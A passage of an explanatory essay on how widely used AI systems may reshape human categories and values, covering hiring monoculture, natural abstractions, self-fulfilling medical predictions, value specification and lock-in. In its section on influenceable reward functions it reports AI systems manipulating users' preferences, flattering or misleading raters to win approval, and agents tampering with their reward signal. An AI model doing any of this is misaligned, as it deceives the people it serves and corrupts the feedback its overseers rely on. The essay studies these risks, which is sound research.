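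Hidden categories should produce less deliberate conformity, because students cannot write for a rubric they have never seen or guessed at. Such categories can still change people by determining what they are offered. A viewer who has never heard of microcommunities may watch what Netflix recommends to theirs, and the system can then adjust the group to fit what they watch. Farrell and Fourcade therefore give a reason to expect fewer people to respond as the law-school deans did, and more to respond like the users of X who followed new accounts.

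### Many decisions from similar models

Even a very flexible model could narrow a practice if nearly everyone relied on it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when competing firms use the same hiring algorithm, the average quality of the people they hire can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own evaluators and nothing unexpected happens.

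In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from a large pool that contains a single outstanding candidate, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own evaluator ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 80% of the time. When an evaluator or the algorithm doesn't rank the candidate first, it ranks them too low to be hired by any firm using that ranking. The two evaluators and the algorithm make mistakes independently of one another.

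| Method | Chance that each firm hires the candidate | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 42% each | 84% |
| One switches to the algorithm | 56% for that firm, 36% for the other | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% each | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They then end up slightly worse off than if neither had used it, because running the same algorithm a second time cannot correct its first ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen under fairly general conditions on the errors in rankings.

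If the algorithm in the example were right 90% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it, so the harm is not inevitable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much quality a hiring market can lose when firms share an algorithm, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models.

Using different models would help only if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Part of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer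 key, because questions with a faulty key make up a larger share of models' apparent errors as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. But if all 20 firms had ranked everyone perfectly, 75% would have got none, so agreement about whom to reject doesn't by itself show that the models were wrong.

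Real applicants have faced similar patterns. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Positions rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, so if the rejections had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. But the models differed. When the researchers had 495 of them assess a sample of applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52.

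In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that post-training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, makes models more alike. They took ten fairly small models from ten providers and had each repeatedly choose between two job applicants, before and after post-training. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom every model rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%.

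Much of the new agreement seems to have come from better judgments of skills and qualifications. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten. An employer who switched providers to avoid that bias might well get another model that has it.

None of these studies measures a change in a concept, and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model each candidate's true value stays the same whatever the firms do. But if the leading essay graders make the same mistakes, being able to choose between providers protects students less than it seems to.

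### Might the categories simply be good ones?

Different models may converge because the distinctions they learn are real. A doctor who begins to distinguish between two diseases after using a model may have learned something true, as the grandmasters seem to have done from AlphaZero. In that case, the practice would have improved by changing to fit the model.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out a general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). To predict how a tank of gas will affect things far away, an observer needs its temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that everyday human concepts largely correspond to them, and that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

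In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which two observers' concepts must match. Suppose two people each study the same two long series of tosses of a biased coin, and make the same predictions. Either person can estimate the bias from just one of the series. Once they know the bias, seeing one series doesn't help them predict the other. So the bias is exactly what the two series have in common, and any concept that fully explains the connection between them must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this reasoning still works when the conditions hold only approximately.

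The theorem does not show how many everyday concepts meet its conditions. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier work and argued that its theorems did not establish its main claims and that there had been few experiments.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued for a related idea and tested it experimentally. They proposed that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. They took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, then did the same for the captions with a language model. They scored the models' agreement by the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was about 0.16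 out of 1, well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance but far from complete agreement.

Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score higher on measures of convergence merely because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, though models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between text and image models fell substantially when tested on millions of items instead of about a thousand. The remaining agreement was mostly coarse. For example, two models might both group dogs together but disagree about which dogs are most alike. The worry about AI reshaping practices mostly concerns fine distinctions, such as the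 difference between a competent essay and a good one.

### Truth or shared training data?

Models could also converge because they learn from the same material. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can translate one language model's internal representations into another's. But language models learn from overlapping text, so they would probably share some categories even if those categories were mistaken. Farrell and colleagues write that large models tend to be less accurate about situations that are rarer in their data. Several models could therefore all miss a distinction that only a small profession makes.

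Comparing pictures with text is a better test because the two kinds of data are very different. They are not independent, however, since people decide what to photograph as well as what to write. For physical kinds, researchers can run a stronger test, using instruments whose readings depend little on how people describe things. A chemist, for example, can compare the melting points of two samples to check whether they are the same substance.

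Social kinds offer fewer checks of this sort. Whether an essay is good, or an applicant suitable, depends partly on what people want from essays and employees. Two departments with different aims could set different standards for a good essay without either being wrong about the facts. A model trained on both departments' grades would learn that they disagree, but it could not settle the disagreement by examining the essays more closely.

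A social category can also become natural because people act on it. Suppose the school that flags students as "at risk" teaches them separately, although its score has little to do with how they are doing. After a few years, the flagged students have lower marks, different friends and different plans. An observer could infer a student's group from any one of these, and group membership would explain much of the connection between marks, friends and plans. The category would then come close to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, though it would not have before the school adopted it.

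Every good model trained on the school's later records would correctly find the two groups, but this agreement would not be evidence that the school was right to separate the students. The theorem requires observers who predict the same data. A school that had never used the score would have produced different data, and equally good models might learn different categories from it.

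## What would this do to telling AI systems what people value?

Developers have to tell an AI system what people value, a task researchers call value specification. They rely on evidence from people, but a widely used AI system can influence the standards that people later report to its developers, just as a school's label can create the groups it describes.

### Ratings, behaviour and written principles

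Chatbots learn partly from ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a rater picks A is

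1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance.

A developer can also infer values from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program analyses someone's behaviour to find goals that would explain it. If a teacher writes long comments on students' arguments and ignores their spelling, the program might infer that the teacher cares more about argument than spelling.

Some developers also write down principles, as Anthropic does for its model Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document directly in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses.

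These methods usually assume that a developer can determine what people value independently of the system. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that learning from ratings and learning from behaviour both treat human preferences as one objective whose authority never changes. They add that constitutions can combine many people's values but do not explicitly deal with how those values change.

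The way a single question is asked can influence the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Their preferences also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An AI system that people use every day for years has many more opportunities to influence them.

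### Asking teachers again after ten years

Suppose a developer is building a writing tutor and asks teachers to compare two essays. One is tidy but has a hollow argument. The other is untidy, and its writer honestly changes their mind halfway through. The share of teachers who prefer the tidy essay is 40% before the essay grader arrives and 80% after ten years with it.

By the formula, a reward model fitted to the early choices would score the tidy essay 0.41 points below the other one, and a model fitted to the later choices would score it 1.39 points above. Each would correctly describe the teachers of its time, but the first would push students away from tidy essays and the second toward them.

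Other methods wouldn't expose the change, because they would rely on teachers who learned their standards from the grader. A program observing the teachers would record them correcting linking words and paragraph lengths. A committee drafting principles would consult experienced teachers, who would define good writing by the features the grader scores.

The later answers could still be the better ones, so the developer has to decide which standards to use.

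### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this decision a mathematical form. The usual model of an AI's task, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with a person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. They write R_θ for the scores a person in that state would give. An action can change θ as well as the situation, so the AI can influence the person who will judge its next action.

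In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob ordinarily scores each showing at −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each showing at +100, and he returns to normal if the system stops. They call this case normatively ambiguous because no single course of action is best by the standards of both versions of Bob.

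Suppose doing nothing scores zero and the system maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur. Over ten steps of conspiracy theories, Bob objects once (−100) and approves nine times (+900), for a total of 800. The system scores higher by converting him than by doing nothing, as it would in any interaction of three steps or more. Recommenders trained on long-term engagement have this kind of objective. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a class of simple cases where a preference change is permanent. If the change raises average scores, a system that plans far enough ahead will score higher by causing it.

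If the system instead uses only Bob's original scores, ten showings total −1,000, so it leaves him alone. But if it first learns his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, under the same rule it will keep him one, and draw him back if he recovers. Asking Bob again would not necessarily help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each:

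| Rule | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Converting Bob pays off after a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI entrenches whatever people wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have given without the AI | People lose improvements that only the AI would have brought about |
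| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI plans badly |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to know which state is correct |
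| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies |

Ordinary RLHF resembles the final-reward rule because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them into approving therefore gets the same reward as one that deserves approval.

We can't tell from the scores alone which influence is bad. Suppose Bob is a child who hates piano lessons, but who would come to love them and be glad that someone had insisted. The scores could be the same, yet many people would now want the AI to influence him. A rule that uses only the scores has to treat the piano lessons and the conspiracy theories alike.

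These very simple examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. However, someone helping a friend can usually get advice from people they haven't influenced, while the developer of a nationwide essay grader may have few such people left to ask.

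Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they instead propose limits on how an AI may change people. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that people looking back at the end would not strongly prefer another path that had been readily available. Teachers who learned their standards from the grader would probably endorse the path that led to those standards, so any protection would have to come from the other limits, such as the one on manipulation.

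### What people would have wanted without the AI

The researcher who questioned Ammann's prediction about recommenders in a reply to *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* thought that even a company with only good intentions would face this problem. The researcher suggested judging an AI by "natural" preferences, the ones people would have had without it. This is the natural-shifts rule in the table. At each step, it averages the scores of all the states a person might have been in, weighted by how likely each would have been if the AI had done nothing.

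Suppose a teacher who has used the essay grader for ten years now gives the tidy, hollow essay +10. Without the grader, there is a 70% chance that she would have given it −10 and a 30% chance that she would have given it +10 anyway. The weighted average is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4, so a writing tutor that followed the rule would steer students away from such essays, even though the teacher now rates them highly.

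The rule has a drawback when an AI changes people for the better. Without an AI tutor, a student might never have learned to enjoy poetry. A tutor following the rule would judge its poetry lessons by the tastes the student would have had without it, and might stop giving them. The reply is that the rule, though it could block welcome changes, would at least keep the AI's effects from being arbitrarily bad.

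Carroll and colleagues show that even this protection is limited. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could push him into becoming one, and he would then hate the life. Without the assistant's influence, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so an assistant that followed his natural preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

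Natural preferences are also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same teacher with and without the grader. Researchers could compare her with teachers elsewhere who don't use it, but only while such teachers exist. The phrase "without the AI" is ambiguous too. If a rival company would have sold the schools a similar grader, the teacher's natural preferences might be much the same as her present ones.

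### How explicit values narrow attention

People's standards can change while their words stay the same. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people adopt a ready-made value from outside and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. In one of Nguyen's examples, two friends on a long European holiday refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached the step goals on their fitness trackers.

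Nguyen calls it application capture when someone describes a value as they did before but uses a metric to decide whether they have achieved it. An academic might sincerely claim to care about wisdom while judging every article by its citations. If the essay grader affected teachers this way, a developer who asked only about their general values would find no change.

Using a metric doesn't always lead to capture. A person can count steps to get healthier, check every few months whether they feel better, and give up the tracker if they don't. Nguyen also accepts that capture can be worth its drawbacks, since a simple target can help people do what they already wanted to do.

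Nguyen's main evidence is Espeland and Sauder's research on law-school rankings. Before the rankings, applicants had to choose between schools with different missions, such as academic research or serving the local community, and this often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions the researchers studied seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. But employers also cared about rank, so some applicants may have followed the rankings for practical reasons, without changing their values.

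In earlier work, Nguyen described a further danger, "value collapse", in which very explicit values discourage people from exploring what else might matter by making it easy to dismiss anything that doesn't fit. Ammann's explanation is that what people value guides what they notice, and an explicit measure gives their attention a sharper boundary. If a school defines success by average marks, teachers may pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom. They are then less likely to discover that the measure leaves these out.

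Ammann expects advanced AI to make this worse, because it can pursue explicit criteria more thoroughly than people do, and in many more areas of life. Someone reading job applications might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should have been looking for something different. A program that ranked applicants strictly by the firm's existing criteria would reject that candidate. The firm would lose a good employee and the chance to learn that its criteria were incomplete.

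This argument is strongest for systems with fixed criteria, but an employer could ask a language model to look for applicants who don't fit the criteria well but seem promising for other reasons. Ammann agrees that making values explicit isn't necessarily harmful if people have other ways of noticing mistakes.

Feelings can also reveal a mistake. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to advance on the standard difficulty scale led to exhaustion and dread. Climbing became enjoyable again when Nguyen chose elegant climbs and focused on moving with control. The misery was evidence that the standard goal was a bad fit. Teachers who found the essays the grader scored highest tedious would have similar evidence, even if they could no longer explain what was missing.

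### When is a change of values legitimate?

Since people's values often change for the better, Ammann proposes judging a change by how it came about. In the essay on performative predictors, she treats a change as illegitimate if something significantly hinders a person's ability to direct it and correct its course.

Someone who suspects that jazz is worth the effort, and keeps going to concerts until they love it, passes this test. Someone who learns to love jazz in a cult that manipulates its members with psychological techniques and drugs fails it. Ammann finds it harder to judge the case of someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender kept offering them videos about it. Nobody coerced this person, but they never set out to like jazz, and the company designed the recommender mainly for profit.

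A further difficulty is that the students most affected by the essay grader may never have changed their values, because they grew up with it and got their first idea of good writing from it. We can still ask whether they could have come across a different idea and adopted it. If every textbook, teacher and writing assistant used the grader's categories, they probably could not.

The test would also reject some changes that people want. For example, a gambler hoping to lose interest in betting might install an app that blocks betting sites for a year and can't be removed. The gambler chose the process but can't correct its course. Ammann accepts that the test would rule out some good changes, but thinks giving it up would risk much worse ones.

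One reader objected that people wouldn't want their most basic values to change. On this view, what Ammann calls value change affects only instrumental values, which matter as means to something else. If you like chocolates and think there are some in a yellow box, you will value the box. When you learn that it is empty, you will stop valuing the box but still like chocolates just as much. If this is right, a developer would need to specify only the basic values and could let everything else vary.

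Ammann replies that one can always explain a change in someone's values by supposing that some deeper value stayed the same. If a man comes to love poetry, we can say that he was seeking pleasure all along. But that would not have helped us predict that he would turn to poetry rather than jazz, and it doesn't explain what he finds good in poetry.

The objection is still useful where people can name the deeper purpose. If good writing matters because it helps readers understand something, researchers could test what readers understand from tidy and untidy essays, without asking teachers to define good writing. The test would not measure other things people want from an essay, such as pleasure or honesty. And developers who tried to specify only basic values would still have to learn those values from what people say and do now.

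### When a goal's terms stop fitting the world

An older problem arises when the AI's picture of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, those things may not be in it, which creates an ontological crisis. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell what its goal requires.

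De Blanc translates between the models. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ matches each state in the new model to one or more old states, then the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). When φ matches s to several old states, the agent averages their values.

In one example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then learns that there are five. A program looked for the translation between the old and new models that made their predictions about the agent's movements and observations match as closely as possible. It matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The right-hand end kept its full value, so the agent would still go there. But if the goal had been the second place from the left, the new middle place would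 have received about half the value, though nobody had decided what it was worth.

This method would take too much computation for large models, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc. One alternative is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those inputs keep their meaning when the model changes. But an agent with that goal might manipulate the signal, much as the AI in Carroll and colleagues' example gains by changing Bob.

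The reverse of an ontological crisis occurs when people's terms change to become more like the machine's. Suppose people distinguish five places in the corridor, but a machine they all rely on distinguishes only four. At first they complain that its directions are confusing near the middle. If they gradually stop treating the middle as a separate place, the complaints will end and a translation between their terms and the machine's will work perfectly.

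In an ontological crisis, the agent has a warning that something is wrong, because its goal no longer clearly refers to anything. There is no comparable warning in the reverse case, where human practices change to fit the AI's categories. People in a real corridor might eventually find the missing place by counting their steps, but teachers who had stopped recognising an honest change of mind as a quality of good writing could not recover it with a simple count.

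### How developers revise their written principles

A constitution is also a category scheme, since it sorts behaviour using terms such as "honesty" and "harm". *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Anthropic says it uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" there because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, having learned from so much human text.

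The meaning of such words therefore depends partly on how people use them. If people began to use "wisdom" for the kind of balanced summary that chatbots often give, a later model trained on their writing could learn that meaning. Its behaviour would then change without anyone editing the constitution, and users might still think it was following the text exactly. Anthropic also credits several Claude models with contributing to the document, so one model's categories could influence the rules for the next, although this doesn't show that they have.

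Developers revise these documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its 2023 version partly because Claude had trouble applying the guidelines to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the replacement explains the reasons behind the company's intentions.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls a living document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, write that it develops as OpenAI collects community feedback and finds new cases that need rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August that clarified how assistants should handle false premises, removed outdated guidance for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

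Feedback of this kind can reveal a situation that the rules don't cover. OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Model Spec, which can reveal a model that breaks the rules. But neither is well suited to detecting a change in a word's meaning, because the people who send feedback would be using the word in its new sense, and so might whoever grades the tests.

More precise rules would reduce this risk but create another. Azar notes that Anthropic moved from rigid rules towards principles but kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. That ban concerns physical things, so its meaning is unlikely to drift much. But a document containing only such rules would leave out whatever its authors had not thought of, and readers might stop looking for it, as Nguyen and Ammann fear. Broad principles cover more cases but depend more on how people understand them.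 Anthropic's explanations may help, because later readers can check whether a new interpretation still serves the original reason, if they understand that reason as its authors did.

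## Could a mistaken set of categories be corrected later?

People often abandon categories that serve them badly. Chicago's merchants, for example, refined their first wheat grades within about two years, and they could still see the dirt that those grades ignored. A scheme that an AI system has spread through a practice may be harder to correct, for four reasons. The evidence for judging it may come from people it has already changed. Those people may have lost the words or skills for what it leaves out. Switching to another scheme may cost too much. Finally, the people who review the scheme may have learned their standards from it.

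### Checks that depend on the model

A medical model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

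Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When it gave everyone radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-growing group and 50 of the fast-growing group were alive after six months. Without radiotherapy, just as many of the slow-growing group survive, but only 30 of the fast-growing group do. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. That measure rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the patients predicted to do badly now do even worse.

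A calibration check would show a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for the fast-growing group and only 30% survived. But the analysts might then retrain the model on the new records. It would predict 30%, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the forecasts would match the results. A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was helping, because a model's accuracy can fall when doctors use it to find high-risk patients and save them.

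The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or nobody. Their simulations used no patient data, so we don't know how often real hospitals make this mistake. Survival means the same thing whatever a model predicts, so researchers could expose the harm by comparing the hospital with others that don't use the model.

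R. S. Kim argues in *Mental AI* (2026) that checks are less reliable for systems that infer people's mental states. Suppose a chatbot infers that a user is anxious, keeps asking about anxiety and suggests avoiding stressful situations. A few weeks later, the user reports more anxiety. The chatbot may have been right from the start, its advice may have made the user anxious, or the user may have learned to call the same feelings anxiety. Kim calls this problem "post-deployment criterion endogeneity", meaning that acting on an inference partly produces the evidence used to check it.

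Kim contrasts external criteria, such as body temperature or loan repayment, with reflexive ones, such as a person's own report of anxiety. A deployed system can change either kind, but a reflexive criterion also depends on how people interpret themselves. "Good writing" is similar because it depends on teachers' own standards. An auditor of the essay grader would therefore have the same difficulty as with the two invented schemes, each of which came to fit the people living under it.

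Researchers could separate the explanations by experiment. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim suggests comparing predictions that a system keeps hidden, shows to people without acting on, or acts on. If users' reports of anxiety moved towards the prediction as soon as they saw it, the label itself would probably be the cause. Kim presents no new data, and accepts that the central claim would fail if independent measures led to the same conclusions as measures taken from people exposed to the system.

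### Lost words and skills

A teacher who senses that the essay grader misses something still has to put it into words. Kim predicts that people who repeatedly encounter a small set of machine-recognised mental categories will describe their feelings in less varied ways, which Kim calls "expressive compression".

The evidence for this is indirect. Kim cites an experiment in which job applicants gave shorter answers when they expected automatic evaluation, and another in which AI-generated ideas made people's stories more alike. Kim also cites an analysis of 351,734 accounts of relationships that found only a weak link between how much detail people gave and how much emotion they expressed. A system that took a long, calm account as a sign of weak feelings would therefore misjudge some people. If those people learned to write more emotionally so that the system would understand them, it would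 seem to become more accurate.

People lose skills they don't practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the decline. A hospital can detect such a decline by counting growths, but a school has no similar measure of how well its teachers can follow an untidy but original argument.

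If teachers typically work for forty years, the last ones who trained before the grader will retire about forty years after it arrives. Some of their knowledge would survive in old essays and books of criticism, but later teachers would need a reason to look there. Nguyen's idea of value collapse suggests that a very explicit measure would discourage them from looking.

### QWERTY and the cost of switching

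People may know of a better option and still not switch. The economist Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that this is why English keyboards still use the QWERTY layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David thought the rival Dvorak layout was faster, and cited US Navy experiments in which the added speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of work.

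W. Brian Arthur (1989) modeled mathematically how chance could settle such a contest. Suppose schools choose one at a time, in random order, between two essay graders, A and B. Half value A ten points more than B, and half value B ten points more than A. Each school that adopts a grader makes it worth one point more to the others, because there are more shared lesson plans and experienced staff. Once A leads by 11 schools, every later school will choose A, even those that prefer B. On average, one grader gets that far ahead after 121 schools have chosen, and either could win. The winner may be the one that would have served schools worse in the long run.

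Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy experiments and evidence that August Dvorak, who helped design the rival layout, had been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can usually make money by organising the switch. In a laboratory experiment, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) had people choose repeatedly between competing platforms, and no group stayed stuck on the worse one.

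The rebuttal is convincing about keyboards, and QWERTY is now a poor example of a bad standard that survived. But anyone can compare keyboards by timing typists, and the result doesn't depend on which layout the judge prefers. Suppose instead that a company developed a better essay grader, and schools tested it by how closely its scores matched the old grader's. The new grader would look worse wherever it corrected the old one's mistakes, so the company could not profit from those corrections.

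AI may also make switching easier. A language model could sort an insurer's old files again under new categories, which would once have taken employees years, but only if the insurer had kept the original files and not just the old codes.

### Reviewers who learned from the scheme

Texas officials could ask experienced scorers to review the essay engine, but the pool of scorers will change. If 5% leave each year and their replacements learned to write for the engine, fewer than half would remember an earlier standard after 14 years. AI reviewers could change much faster, because a company can replace every copy of a model on the same day. If it trained the new model partly on the old one's judgments, the new reviewer might approve the scheme for the same reasons. A second opinion from another company's model would help only if that model made different mistakes, and the tests described earlier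 found that models' mistakes overlapped considerably.

New reviewers can also bring new ideas. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances when older scientists die and a generation with better views replaces them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly, and he worries that people could lose this source of change once they can choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that come after them. A developer who rewards each new model for agreeing with the previous one would make that choice on a small scale. But a developer could also correct every copy of a model at once, which nobody can do with the members of a profession.

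### How American psychiatry dropped a diagnosis

American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the 1952 first edition of their diagnostic manual, the DSM. They removed it in 1973, though many of them had trained under the old classification and thought they had good reason to believe it. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, explains that clinicians had drawn their conclusions from people who sought treatment, and that some theories came from studies of prisoners. Their evidence, like a lender's repayment records, came only from a selected group.

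Other researchers had studied people who were not patients. Alfred Kinsey surveyed thousands of Americans and found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists believed. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared psychological tests of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, and found that the gay men showed no more signs of disturbance than the heterosexual men. Psychiatrists mostly ignored this work. The second edition of the manual, in 1968, moved homosexuality to a different heading but still listed it as a disorder.

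Gay and lesbian activists forced the change by disrupting the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971 and bringing the research to psychiatrists' attention. Two of them, Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings, spoke at the 1971 meeting about the stigma the diagnosis caused, and returned the next year with a psychiatrist, John Fryer. Fryer appeared as "H. Anonymous" in a rubber mask and told the audience that he was a homosexual and a psychiatrist, according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019).

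The activists could view the classification from outside because of their own lives as well as the research. They knew gay people who were not ill, and they had a community where they could say so. Even so, the classification had influenced some of the people it described. Drescher notes that some earlier gay groups had accepted being called ill as an alternative to being condemned as immoral.

The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed that a mental disorder must involve distress or general difficulty in functioning. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, describe how he attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists and came to see that many gay people had neither. Some colleagues thought homosexuality was a disorder because it was less than ideal. Spitzer replied that they would then also have to count racism and religious fanaticism as disorders.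 Drescher says the association's Nomenclature Committee agreed with the change, but according to Zachar and Kendler, Spitzer expected to lose there and bypassed it.

The association's board approved the removal in December 1973. Opponents then demanded a vote of the members, which the board's side won by 5,854 to 3,810 with 367 abstentions, according to the APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum*. The correction was incomplete, because a replacement diagnosis covered people who were distressed by their attraction to the same sex. This presumably let psychiatrists go on charging insurers for attempts to change that attraction. The last version of the diagnosis stayed in the manual until 1987.

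Zachar and Kendler compare this with astronomers' decision in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet. The decision didn't change Pluto, but living where people regard homosexuality as a disorder changes what being gay is like. Some of the distress that the replacement diagnosis treated as a symptom could therefore have come from stigma that the original diagnosis helped create.

The case shows that people can correct an entrenched classification, even when the profession in charge of it has ignored contrary evidence for years. But psychiatry had never treated most gay people, so researchers could still study those who had not been patients, and gay people knew about the label and could organise against it. Viewers in one of Netflix's microcommunities don't know who the other members are, so they would find it harder to organise. We also can't use this case to estimate how often corrections succeed,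 because it was chosen as an example of success.

### Could AI preserve values for millions of years?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue for the much larger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and have institutions pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They use AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do.

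MacAskill describes how this might happen. A dominant government or company would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give that AGI control over machines that served as police and soldiers. It would store copies of the original AGI in many places. Unlike American judges, who can't ask James Madison what he meant, the institution could reload the original whenever later versions learned something new and check that those versions still had the same goals.

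Keeping copies can make information last far longer than any one copy would. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given century, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and restores the version that most of them share, the chance of losing the original in that century falls to about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%.

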